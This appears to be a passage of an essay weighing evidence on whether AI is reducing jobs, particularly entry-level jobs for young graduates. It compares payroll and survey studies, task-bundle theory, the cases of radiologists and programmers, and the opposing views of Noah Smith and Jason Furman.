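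Two checks weaken the case against AI. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. The most exposed group gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30, leaving it 17 points below its pre-pandemic position. The education check matters more, because comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated effect, from 18 points to 9, and leaves it only weakly significant. The pandemic may have left young graduates less well prepared, which would make 18 too high. But AI may be best at the knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

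### Studies that find little or no effect

The first Yale Budget Lab report, which Brookings describes, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The labour market looked broadly stable, whereas large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the share of workers in the jobs most at risk. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

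Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study recent graduates, a group Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about. They chose June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and because 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

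The national figures look healthy too. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late September, Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) reported mounting evidence that the year's job-market recovery had regained momentum. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) uses the official payroll figures for November, published on 4 December, to follow long-run shifts in jobs between industries, which it attributes to automation, computers, the internet "and now maybe AI". The "maybe" is appropriate because the payroll figures don't show workers' ages or occupations.

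### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counts. Suppose 100 people graduate and 60 of them would normally enter exposed occupations. This year only 50 do, and the other ten wait tables. The number entering exposed jobs has fallen by a sixth, but unemployment hasn't changed. Payroll records sorted by occupation would show this drop, while Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rates would not. The lower pay in the Census Bureau paper fits this explanation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

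The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points for those workers amounts to at most a little over 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. A study of the whole country's mix of occupations could easily miss that.

A third reason, which is harder to dismiss, comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison of their data with the American Community Survey, a very large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are nearly the same, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers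 did slightly worse than others in the ADP data but much better in the survey. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey.

ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than typical employers, so some young people may have found jobs exposed to AI at firms outside the sample. The decline in white-collar industries is probably real, whatever its cause, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country would very likely exaggerate it.

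### Tasks and jobs

Experienced office workers have kept their jobs even though AI can do so much office work. In their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that this is because AI can automate a task without automating the job. Most jobs are bundles of tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, a paper by Garicano, Li and Wu, argues that the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of the job. A bundle is weak if separating the task costs little and strong if it costs a lot.

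Suppose a customer-service call takes ten minutes and AI could handle six of them. If passing the caller between the AI and a person wastes seven minutes, the firm is better off leaving the whole call to the person. Wu found a similar case at a Chinese customer-service company that had used its own AI model for two years. The company still needed human agents because nobody could tell in advance which routine calls would turn delicate, and a manager said constant switching would cost too much.

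In Silicon Continent, Garicano gives two more reasons why bundles hold together. Doing one task can make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan more accurately after speaking to the patient. Somebody also has to take responsibility when a result is wrong. An accountant signs the audit and carries the legal risk, while a bookkeeping clerk mostly records transactions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 percent through 2034 and that of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6 percent. These are forecasts, so they illustrate the theory but don't confirm it.

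Horses on corn farms also had a strong bundle of tasks. Early tractors could plough but couldn't cultivate between the rows, so farmers still needed horses until the Farmall could do both. Similarly, a customer-service agent's job is safe only until AI can handle the delicate calls as well as the routine ones. Legal responsibility should protect jobs for longer, because even if the software improves, lawmakers would still have to change the rules.

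Garicano concludes that AI will not cause mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition. Strong bundles alone can't guarantee this outcome. They explain why a firm still needs accountants, but if each accountant can serve twice as many clients, the number of jobs depends on how many more clients seek their services.

### Radiologists and programmers

That is the question of price elasticity. To answer it for an occupation, we need to know how the price of its work, the amount of work and the number of workers have changed.

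American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. In a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, Garicano said that radiology was one of the best-paid medical specialties and that hiring was at a record high. Radiologists have more work partly because the population is ageing, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

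Scan prices are a poor guide to the effect of faster readings. American patients rarely pay the full price themselves, and insurers and public programmes negotiate or set most fees, so scans may not get cheaper when radiologists read them faster. If there is a long queue, they can also read more scans without any fall in price.

Radiology is weak evidence that cheaper work creates more jobs, because an ageing population also raises demand for scans. If AI let each radiologist read 20 percent more scans while ageing raised demand by 30 percent, hospitals would need about 8 percent more radiologists, even if lower prices did not increase demand. Population growth similarly kept American farm employment rising until 1910.

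Software is a better test, since AI now does much of the coding. The cost of writing a given program has surely fallen, yet Smith shows that software developers have become a larger share of American workers. If cheaper software explains the increase, demand for it must be elastic, as demand for cotton cloth was in the early nineteenth century. But Smith gives no figures for software prices or output, and firms write a lot of software for their own use, which has no price.

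The AI boom is another reason for the growth. Smith cites Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, who finds that the professional occupations closest to the boom, including software development, have added about 730,000 jobs above trend. Some of those people build AI systems or adapt them for customers, so they are more like the engineers who designed tractors than the farmhands who drove them. Their jobs depend on continued investment in AI.

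AI's effect on developers' jobs also depends on age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include software development among the AI-exposed occupations where early-career employment has fallen substantially. Demand for beginners can therefore shrink even when total demand for programming is elastic. The elasticity formula doesn't capture this because it doesn't distinguish between workers in the same industry.

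### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Automating one stage of a process can create more work at the next. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues combined data on 15 million uses of Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

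About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking what AI produced.

Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. The scientists also reported their own impressions, and a longer list of untested ideas may include many not worth testing. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a computer can check a mathematical proof but somebody has to make and test a new protein.

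The reaper had a similar effect, because people still had to gather and tie the grain it cut. The scientists' backlog will create laboratory jobs only if someone pays for the experiments, and those jobs will last only until robots can run the experiments more cheaply. Hall reports that automated labs can be prohibitively expensive.

### Smith's optimism and Furman's worry

Noah Smith made the optimistic case in September 2026 in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. The employment rate of Americans in their prime working years is near its record high, even though tariffs and the war with Iran should have lowered it. The number of translators has held up, although translation looks like an obvious job for AI. In a Census Bureau survey, 10 percent of firms using AI said AI did a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Most firms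 reported no change in employment, but more reported an increase than a decrease.

Noahpinion also cites research by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who find that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, including for entry-level jobs. The Economist estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. Smith's explanation is that people don't fully understand how they create value at work. They see AI doing their tasks and expect to lose their jobs, but then find other useful things to do.

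This is strong evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. It is less informative about beginners. Growing companies may be the ones that can afford AI, so adopting it may not have caused the hiring. Smith also acknowledges that the survey counts companies, not jobs, so a small company that hired two people has as much weight as a large one that stopped recruiting graduates. Layoff figures leave out people who were never hired.

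Smith expects people to keep working because AI agents that act more independently will be less reliable, and someone will have to supervise them. That may well be true for years, but one experienced person might supervise many agents.

Jason Furman worries about how anyone will become that experienced person. He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017 and had been a junior staffer there in the 1990s. He thinks AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95 percent of his old junior job. He estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. AI could not have replaced him as chairman, because that job was mostly meetings, speeches and briefings, but he learned to do it partly by being a junior staffer.

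Furman relies on his own judgement of one small office and offers almost no data. He also thinks junior staff at the neighbouring National Economic Council are safer, because they spend more of their time running meetings and building coalitions. Even so, his worry is more serious than the number of lost junior jobs would suggest, because those jobs also train people. An employer pays to train a beginner, but a competitor may hire that person away five years later. If AI does the beginner's work more cheaply, each employer has a reason to stop training, even though all of them will need experienced people later. Farm mechanisation rarely caused this problem, because farms needed fewer experienced workers each decade, and offices and factories were willing to train the young.

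Smith and Furman could both be right, since total employment can stay high while it gets harder to start a career.

| Measure | Would favour Smith | Would favour Furman |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Recovers while AI use keeps growing | Keeps falling, including in national data |
| Earnings of the most exposed graduates | Catch up within a few years | Stay lower into their thirties |
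| Software employment once AI investment slows | Keeps growing, with beginners included | Grows only for experienced staff, or shrinks |
| Experienced workers | New ones keep coming up from junior jobs | Become scarce and expensive in the 2030s |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment in the ADP data by age and exposure, so it should show early whether the gap is closing. A fall in the number of workers in their late twenties would not prove that AI had started to replace them, because people who weren't hired at 23 in 2024 will be missing from the count of 27-year-olds in 2028, even if firms treat 27-year-olds no worse than before. Rising layoffs among workers over 30 in exposed occupations would be much better evidence of replacement, and would support Amodei's warning more than Smith's or Furman's view.
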